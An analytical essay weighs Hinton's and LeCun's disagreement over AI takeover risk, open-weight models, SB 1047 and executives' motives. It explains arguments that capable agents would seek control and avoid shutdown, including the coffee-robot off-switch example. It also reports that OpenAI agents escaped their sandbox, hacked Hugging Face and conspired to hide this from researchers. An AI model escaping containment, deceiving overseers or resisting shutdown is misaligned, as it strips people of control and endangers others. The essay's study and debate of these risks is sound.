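SB 1047 would not have applied to a small company training a small model, but LeCun's worry makes more sense when applied to the bill's indirect effects. Small developers mostly build on models that large companies give away, so they would suffer if those companies stopped. Harry Godfrey of the Little Tech Association, which represents startups, made this argument in July 2026, when he told Bloomberg Television that a ban on open models would threaten the survival of hundreds of companies.

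SB 1047 would have given companies like Meta some reason to stop releasing open models. If someone else spent less than $10 million modifying an open model, the original developer would still have had to take reasonable care that the modified version would not cause critical harm. That is hard to promise when the software runs on other people's computers. However, Meta reported using about 3.8 × 10^25 operations to train the largest version of Llama 3.1, its leading open model that summer. This was only 38% of the bill's threshold, so the burden would have fallen on later, larger models.

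LeCun overstated his case when he told Tegmark that success for the warnings would "inevitably" leave AI to a few companies. Restrictions can also hurt the companies that supposedly benefit from them. In June 2026 Washington pulled Anthropic's model Fable 5, and Constantin (2026) noted in *Anthropic's open-weights silence after its own Fable 5 ban* that Anthropic had then made much the same case as the signatories of the open-weights letter. A few companies could also come to dominate AI without help from regulators, because the largest models cost so much to train.

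Even Sam Altman, whom LeCun had accused by name, has come close to LeCun on the weaker claim that fear can help to concentrate control. SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman voices fears that control of AI could be centered in* reports that Altman is worried about a handful of companies or people controlling AI. He also takes seriously the possibility that AI could escape human control, but thinks that fear of this could help to put control in the hands of a few. Altman runs one of the companies in question, so he may have his own reasons for saying so.

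### Which danger is worse

LeCun's argument depends mostly on his fourth premise. He told Tegmark that a few companies in China and on the West Coast of the United States would control people's "entire digital diet", and asked what this would mean for democracy and cultural diversity. These are serious harms, but he did not weigh them against an AI takeover. He considered the takeover scenarios "preposterous", and on that view a rule meant to prevent one protects against nothing, so almost any harm it causes is too great.

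The comparison depends on how much the rule changes each risk. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a rule raises the chance of a few companies controlling AI by 20 percentage points and lowers the chance of a takeover by 1 point. Ignoring the rule's other effects, it is worth having if a takeover would be more than 20 times as bad as control by a few companies, and most people would probably say that human extinction is. Ng estimates that the whole risk of a takeover is below 1 in 10 million, in which case even a rule that removed all of it, with the same 20-point increase in the other risk, would be worth having only if a takeover were more than 2 million times as bad.

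So two people could agree about what companies want and what lawmakers do, and still reach opposite conclusions about SB 1047. LeCun would add that the rule might not lower the takeover risk at all. He told Tegmark that the campaign would have the opposite of the effect Tegmark wanted. Hinton thinks open models make AI more dangerous. If they make it safer, then restricting them does harm on both sides of the comparison, and the fourth premise becomes much easier to defend.

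Two claims in LeCun's post are also in tension. He objected that regulating research assumes that AI developers are "incompetent, reckless, self-destructive, or evil", and answered, "They are not." But he also accused the heads of three leading developers of trying to capture the industry, and predicted a catastrophe if a few companies controlled it. He could reply that concentrated power is dangerous even when decent people hold it. That is a good argument, but Hinton could also use it to justify having governments supervise the people who build the most powerful systems.

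### LeCun's own interest

If executives' interests are a reason to doubt their warnings, LeCun's interests deserve the same scrutiny. He worked for Meta in 2023, and The Decoder suggested that the company might want its open models to become a kind of operating system for AI, as Android is for phones, so that it could attract developers and sell services on top. TechRadar's *AI is not the problem but regulation might be a big one* noted the irony of a Meta scientist warning against control by a few West Coast companies.

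The Decoder also gave a reason to think LeCun was speaking for himself. A scientist of his standing could choose his employer, and he may have started Meta's open-source strategy.

LeCun's departure from Meta in late 2025 is evidence that he is sincere, because he went on calling the warnings false and harmful when he no longer had to defend the company's strategy. Like Hinton's departure from Google, it doesn't show that he is right. LeCun also still has commercial interests. His new company, AMI Labs, builds world models for industry, according to *‘I think he’s completely deluded’* (Constantin, 2026). World models learn to predict how their surroundings will change, and LeCun has long promoted them as an alternative to large language models. Investors who expected language models to become superhuman soon would have less reason to fund him.

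### LeCun's view of the executives

LeCun has given several explanations for the executives' warnings, not all of them consistent. In 2023 he described a lobbying campaign by people he thought were partly sincere. Later, while still at Meta, he wrote that to call AI dangerous and keep building it, Amodei must either be "intellectually dishonest and/or morally corrupt" or have a "huge superiority complex", The Decoder reported. He also told Axios not to listen to chief executives, because they had "a vested interest in propping up the power of the products they sell", according to Capacity.

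In October 2026 LeCun took the warnings to be sincere. He told Forlini (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, that Amodei was "completely deluded", and later called him "crazy". He blamed the influence of effective altruism, a movement that has put a lot of money and effort into reducing risks from AI, and said that its followers inside AI companies suffered from "paranoia". He said that Amodei and Altman frighten the public and hurt the industry when they tell people AI could kill everyone, and called this "the worst marketing campaign you can possibly imagine".

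If this is right, the executives are not issuing the warnings to sell products. The remark to Axios could still be true, because boasting about what a model can do may attract customers even if talk of extinction drives them away. The lobbying charge could also be true, since a message that puts off customers might still persuade a senator. But a company would have to expect large benefits from the resulting rules to make up for the lost customers, and OpenAI and Google opposed the most important bill that the warnings had produced in 2024.

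To justify calling Amodei "deluded", LeCun would also have to show that the danger Amodei describes isn't real. He could argue that warnings help companies without settling whether AI is dangerous.

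## Why Hinton and LeCun disagree about takeover risk and open models

Hinton and LeCun both expect machines to become more intelligent than people. According to TechSpot, LeCun told the BBC in June 2023 that there was no question this would happen, though it might take decades. They disagree about what such a machine would do and whether its builders could get it under control in time. This disagreement partly explains their views on open models.

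### Why Hinton expects machines to seek control

Hinton's argument is about how AI agents pursue goals, and it doesn't require a machine to hate anyone. He set it out in a July 2025 interview with the journalist Nicholas Thompson, transcribed in Digital Watch's *Are we creating alien beings?* (2025). An AI agent is a system that carries out tasks instead of only answering questions. To reach the goal people gave it, it has to form subgoals, or intermediate aims, just as someone travelling from Switzerland to North America first has to get to an airport.

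Some subgoals help with almost any task. A system can do more of what people asked for if it has more power, and it can't do any of it once it's switched off. Hinton therefore expects capable agents to work out that they should gain control and avoid shutdown. He first called this a self-preservation instinct, then corrected himself: "It's not an instinct. It would be figured out by them."

In September 2026 Hinton gave the *Atlantic* the example of an AI that has to reduce carbon dioxide in the atmosphere. A moderately intelligent agent would conclude that the best way is to get rid of people, but a really smart one would realise that people want less carbon dioxide so that they can live in a better world (Ma, 2026, *'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end*). So he doesn't expect greater intelligence to make misunderstandings worse, but he worries that a system could understand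 what people meant and still care mainly about completing its task. He said that even a benevolent superintelligence would often take control "because that's the way to get stuff done".

Hinton's argument shows that control is useful to an agent, but not that the agent will seize it. An agent that books flights would gain little from controlling a government, and an agent that expects people to catch it has a reason to behave. The argument is much stronger for systems that have large, open-ended goals and are far more capable than the people supervising them.

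### LeCun's answer and his guardrails

LeCun calls the fear of takeover "a projection of human nature on machines". He thinks people seek dominance because they evolved as a social species, and that machines have no such history.

This is a good answer to the *Terminator* films, but Hinton's argument doesn't depend on a wish to dominate. Stuart Russell made the point to LeCun in an online debate in 2019, with the example of a robot whose only goal is to fetch coffee. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a person will switch the robot off on the way, and the robot has a button that disables that person. Pressing the button raises the robot's chance of fetching the coffee from 90% to 100%, so it presses the button.

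LeCun replied that no competent engineer would build that robot without adding safeguards to its objective. If the robot earns 1 point for the coffee and loses 100 for disabling someone, pressing the button earns it −99 points, compared with an average of 0.9 for leaving the person alone. Russell was right about what the robot does by default, but a designer who foresees the problem can fix it, as LeCun argued. However, the penalty would not stop the robot from tricking the person into leaving the room, and designers have to foresee more of these alternatives as systems become more intelligent.

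LeCun has developed the idea of safeguards into a design he calls objective-driven AI. Developers train today's chatbots to refuse dangerous requests, but users can often persuade them to comply. LeCun's system would use a world model to predict the results of its possible actions, compare them with its objective and a set of fixed guardrails, and carry out only a plan that respects the guardrails. However, the guardrails can only block harms that the world model predicts and that someone has described correctly. A system that searches for the best route to an objective is also the kind of system that would find the subgoals Hinton describes.

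Hinton's own proposal, made in August 2025, was that developers should give a superintelligence something like a maternal instinct, because he argued that people won't be able to dominate it. The only case he knew of in which a less intelligent being controls a more intelligent one was a baby controlling its mother. Rogelberg (2026) quotes him in *‘Godfather of AI’ says tech companies aren’t concerned with the AI endgame*: "They will be the mothers, and we will be the babies." He told the podcast One Decision that he saw no chance of stopping AI development and that a benevolent superintelligence was "the only hope".

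LeCun answered on LinkedIn that Hinton's idea of a maternal instinct for AI was a simplified version of what he himself had been proposing for years. He named submission to humans and empathy as two guardrails that engineers should build in, the equivalent of animal instincts. The two men are unusually close here, since both want drives that the system cannot discard. But they differ over submission, because a mother cares for her baby without obeying it. Hinton has largely given up on people staying in charge and hopes that the machines will be kind, while LeCun expects people to keep giving the orders. Hinton also admitted that he didn't know how to build a maternal instinct into a machine.

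### Jet engines and second chances

LeCun thinks engineers will make AI safe as they build it. He told the BBC that nobody in 1930 could have explained how to make a turbojet safe, because nobody had invented one yet, and that turbojets later became extremely reliable. He also said that an AI would run in a data centre with an off switch, and that if people realise a system isn't safe, "you just don't build it".

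LeCun repeated the comparison in Seoul on 12 October 2026, saying that with proper safety standards, developing AI is safer than building jet aircraft. He also said that AI advances gradually and in many separate fields, so a superhuman system won't suddenly appear and rule over people, according to the Korean news report *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박* (박, 2026).

Jets did become safe, partly because engineers learned from crashes. After the Comet airliner disasters of 1954, investigators found metal fatigue in the wreckage, and their findings changed how engineers design aircraft. This method works only if people are still able to learn from the failure. "If it takes over, you don't get a second chance," Hinton told the *Guardian* in an interview covered by Constantin (2026), in *‘We’re creating alien beings’*. An AI might also try to deceive its inspectors, which a jet engine doesn't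 do.

Gradual progress would greatly help LeCun's case, because weaker systems would fail first, in ways people could survive. Hinton doesn't rule this out. In an interview published on 3 November 2026, he predicted a serious AI accident that year or the next, such as a large power failure or a week without a working financial system. According to a Chinese translation, 新浪网's *“AI教父”最新警告* (2026), he compared it to Chernobyl and thought people would recover and finally take the risk seriously. Landymore (2026) also covered the warning in *AI Godfather Says to Get Ready for a Chernobyl-Style "Blackout*." The disagreement is about whether such accidents will come early enough and whether developers will respond to them.

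### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 hundreds of OpenAI agents got out of the closed environment where the company was running them and broke into Hugging Face.

LeCun told Forlini that he had "zero concerns" about this and similar incidents, which he called "totally preventable". "Those agents are doing exactly what they've been asked to do," he said. He blamed the "leaky and horribly designed" sandboxes, the closed environments meant to contain the agents, and AI companies that don't understand cybersecurity.

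Hinton called the incident a warning and compared it to the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. In the *Atlantic* interview, he said that people had told the agents to work out how to exploit a software flaw, and that the agents had learned to cooperate and had conspired to hide what they were doing from the researchers.

The two readings overlap. If the agents were doing what people had asked, that is close to Hinton's premise that systems pursue their goals at the expense of other things people care about. LeCun's explanation doesn't cover the deception, unless someone asked for that too. But he is right that the agents needed a way out, and a better sandbox might have stopped them.

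"Preventable" is also a weak reassurance, because Ma reported that OpenAI disclosed further hacks in September, some of which happened after it had added safeguards in response to the July attack. In 2023 LeCun told Max Tegmark that AI developers were not incompetent. He now says they lack a basic grasp of security, and if he is right, his assurance that they will engineer safety along the way is harder to accept.

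### How capable the systems are

LeCun is also calm because he thinks current systems are not intelligent enough to take over. At Davos in January 2026, he said that large language models would never reach humanlike intelligence and that a completely different approach was needed, according to Fortune (2026). When Thompson put a similar argument to Hinton in 2025, Hinton replied that the models were improving at reasoning and at modelling the world.

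During 2026 AI systems solved several famous open problems in mathematics, which is strong evidence against low estimates of their abilities. LeCun has partly adjusted his view. In Seoul he said that current AI reproduces knowledge people have already gathered, except in mathematics and software development. The software exception is a large one, because an AI would need to write and analyse software to break into computers.

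These results don't show whether people can control such systems. A proof checker can confirm that a proof is correct, but no comparable test can show how an agent will behave once it has the chance to escape supervision. A system may also excel at mathematics but understand the physical world poorly, as LeCun maintains. But even if he is right about language models, that only postpones the problem, since he is trying to build their more capable successors.

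### The probability estimates

Hinton usually puts the chance that AI wipes out humanity at 10% to 20%. Constantin's report on the *Guardian* interview of 13 October 2026 gave the period as "the coming decades". Jacob Coxon had claimed that the risk over the next ten years was above 10%. Hinton responded on the BBC's *Newsnight* on 9 September that about 10% seemed a reasonable guess, but that nobody knew how to estimate it. He also said that he once expected the danger in 30 to 50 years, then in 10 to 20, and now in perhaps ten years or less, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *“AI教父”辛顿* (2026).

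Hinton's figures don't all measure the same thing. In 2025 he told Thompson that the risk was about 20% within 20 years, while Rogelberg gives 10% to 20% as the chance of extinction after superintelligence arrives. If superintelligence had a 50% chance of arriving within the period, a 20% risk after its arrival would mean a 10% risk overall.

It is also odd that the probability has moved so little while the expected date has come so much closer. Hinton had already said about 10% in 2023, according to 凤凰网's *辛顿回怼黄仁勋* (2026). This suggests that the figure expresses how seriously he takes the risk more than it measures anything, and he more or less said so when he told Thompson that such numbers were "all just gut feelings". When Jensen Huang of Nvidia complained that the estimate had no basis in science, Hinton replied that he wasn't making a specific prediction, and that nobody would board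 a bus with a 10% chance of crashing. The comparison shows why a rough estimate can be enough to act on, but giving up advanced AI could be a much bigger sacrifice than skipping a bus.

Hinton once said that the probability of an AI takeover was very likely above 1% and below 99%, and that "pretty much all the experts can agree on that", according to Fortune. LeCun clearly disagrees, since he has called extinction by AI less likely than an asteroid wiping out humanity.

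### What expert disagreement is worth

Hinton wrote on X in November 2023 that since LeCun thought the risk of takeover was minuscule, LeCun must be giving almost no weight to "the opinions of many other equally qualified experts". According to Benzinga, LeCun replied that he just thought Hinton and those experts were making wrong assumptions.

Hinton's point is partly arithmetic. Suppose LeCun puts the risk at 1 in 10,000 and an equally qualified colleague puts it at 10%. If LeCun takes a simple average of the two, he ends up at about 5%. To stay below even 0.1%, he has to give his colleague's opinion a weight of less than 1%. Other methods produce lower estimates. The geometric mean of the odds, which treats a tenfold difference the same way anywhere on the scale, gives about 0.3%, still more than 30 times his original figure.

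Whether he should average depends on why the two disagree. If two equally careful people add up a restaurant bill and get different totals, each should become less confident, because either could have made the mistake. But if one finds the other's mistake, they can keep their own answer. Someone can also give the other's opinion less weight if they have evidence the other lacks. And ten experts who all learned their view from one person shouldn't count as ten separate opinions.

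LeCun claimed to have found the error in the others' reasoning, but Hinton thinks he has found one in LeCun's, and no calculation or experiment has yet shown which of them is right. LeCun is confident that the others' assumptions are false, but equally qualified people disagree about that too. His confidence could therefore justify giving the others' views somewhat less weight, but not ignoring them.

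The reasoning Hinton urged on LeCun should also lower Hinton's own estimate, and he seems to accept this. In 2024 he said that his own view of the risk was above 50%, but that he gave a lower figure to take account of people who disagreed.

All of these people are experts at building neural networks, but that may not make them good at forecasting how machines and societies will affect each other. Hinton has acknowledged that his 2016 prediction that AI would largely replace radiologists within five years was wrong by about a factor of three. A commenter on Marcus's account of the quarrel guessed that 1,000 physicists polled in 1950 would all have called nuclear weapons an existential threat, while ten leading AI researchers would give at least four different answers. The physicists had a tested theory and two destroyed cities as evidence. The disagreement among AI researchers is a reason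 to distrust confident estimates of the risk, whether high or low.

### Skynet and nuclear weapons

LeCun asked whether an open-source Skynet could have taken over, implying that it could not because no single system could easily overpower all the others if many people had powerful AI of their own. Hinton answered, "Let's open source nuclear weapons too to make them safer," and added that the good guys "will always have bigger ones". LeCun replied that AI "is designed to make humanity smarter, not wipe out entire cities", and that he failed to see the relevance, as Benzinga reported.

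Hinton has since made the comparison more carefully. Most groups can't build a nuclear bomb because enriched uranium and plutonium are hard to get. For AI, the equivalent obstacle is the enormous cost of training a leading model. A developer who publishes the weights removes that obstacle, because criminals or a hostile state can then adapt the model to their own purposes for a tiny fraction of the original cost.

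The comparison holds best on the point that nobody can undo a release. Amodei stressed this to Congress in 2023, according to *Yann LeCun Calls Anthropic's Dario Amodei a 'Medieval Obscurantist' in Open-Weights Feud* (Faisal, 2026). A developer who keeps a model closed can still release it later, which is a good reason to wait when nobody is sure how dangerous the model is.

The comparison with a warhead fails because a warhead has almost no use except destruction, while people use open models for medicine, teaching and ordinary software. Universities can study open models that they could never afford to train, including how to make them safe. Defenders gain too, because a hospital can run an open model on its own computers to look for security flaws before an attacker finds them. According to French Tech Journal's *LLM-pilled*, LeCun made a similar point in 2026 at VivaTech, a technology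 fair in Paris, saying that email had brought spam and scams and that people had fixed those too.

How well this works depends on the attack. Once someone finds a flaw in a program, one patch can protect every user who installs it. But a new virus needs to get out only once to spread, and a vaccine may take a year or more to reach most people. So it could make sense to release a model that is good at programming and hold back one that could help design a pathogen. Hinton in his joke and LeCun in his question both treat open models as a single category.

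Nuclear weapons are also a poor guide to takeover, because they only threaten people when other people use them. LeCun's Skynet argument has a different weakness here, because it depends on many AI systems checking one another. Copies of one model share its faults, and Hinton points out that they can also share what they learn. In July the OpenAI agents worked together. Open release also undermines LeCun's point about the off switch, because copies may be running in thousands of places at once. But OpenAI had kept its weights private, and that didn't prevent the attack on Hugging Face.

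### Who controls the information

LeCun's main reason for defending open models is the worry he put to Tegmark in 2023, that a few companies would control people's information. He considers this a greater danger than takeover. According to French Tech Journal, he has since added that people will get their information through AI assistants and that every model, like every newspaper, has some bias. He is promoting Project Tapestry, a scheme for many organisations to train a shared model while each keeps its own data.

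On 22 November 2026, LeCun wrote on X that Amodei had always exaggerated the risks of AI because he wanted open models "made illegal" and hoped to "stay in control". LeCun compared such a ban to the Ottoman Empire's ban on printing in Arabic, Faisal reported.

LeCun's worry about information has an advantage over Hinton's case because it doesn't depend on any forecast about superintelligence. His comparison with the printing press is weaker, because a book cannot break into a computer. A diverse supply of information also may not require companies to publish their most powerful models. Open models a year or so behind the best might support many different assistants, though LeCun could reply that most people would still use the best one.

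Hinton doesn't trust the few companies either. In the November interview he said that Altman, Musk and Zuckerberg understood the risks but would rather make money. He wants an independent agency, like the one that approves drugs in the United States, to require strong evidence before a model is released that it will do more good than harm. LeCun would rather spread the technology so widely that no company or agency can control it. It would be hard to get an open-weight model approved under Hinton's rule, because the evidence would have to cover any changes other people might later make to it.
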